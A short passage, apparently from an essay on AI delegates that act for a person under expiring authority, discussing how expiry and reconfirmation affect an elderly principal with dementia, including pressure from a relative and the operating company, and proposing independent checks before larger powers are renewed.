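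Expiry can also fail people who are still alive. A woman with dementia may miss the deadline to renew her delegate's authority just when she most needs help, which is the problem that durable powers of attorney were meant to solve. Control of the delegate should pass to someone she chose while she was well, and the delegate should keep paying for her food and care during the change. If she chose nobody, a court would have to appoint someone, and it would need to act faster than courts usually do.

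Reconfirmation gives other people regular chances to put pressure on the principal. Suppose she is 85, and her son lives in a flat that her delegate pays for. He might bring her the phone every month and tell her where to put her finger. The company that runs the delegate also loses a customer if she stops, so it has reason to make renewal easy and refusal confusing. Removing the deadline wouldn't protect her, since the payments would continue without anybody asking her. It would be safer to have her renew small payments less often, and to have someone independent of both her son and the company speak to her alone before she renews larger powers.
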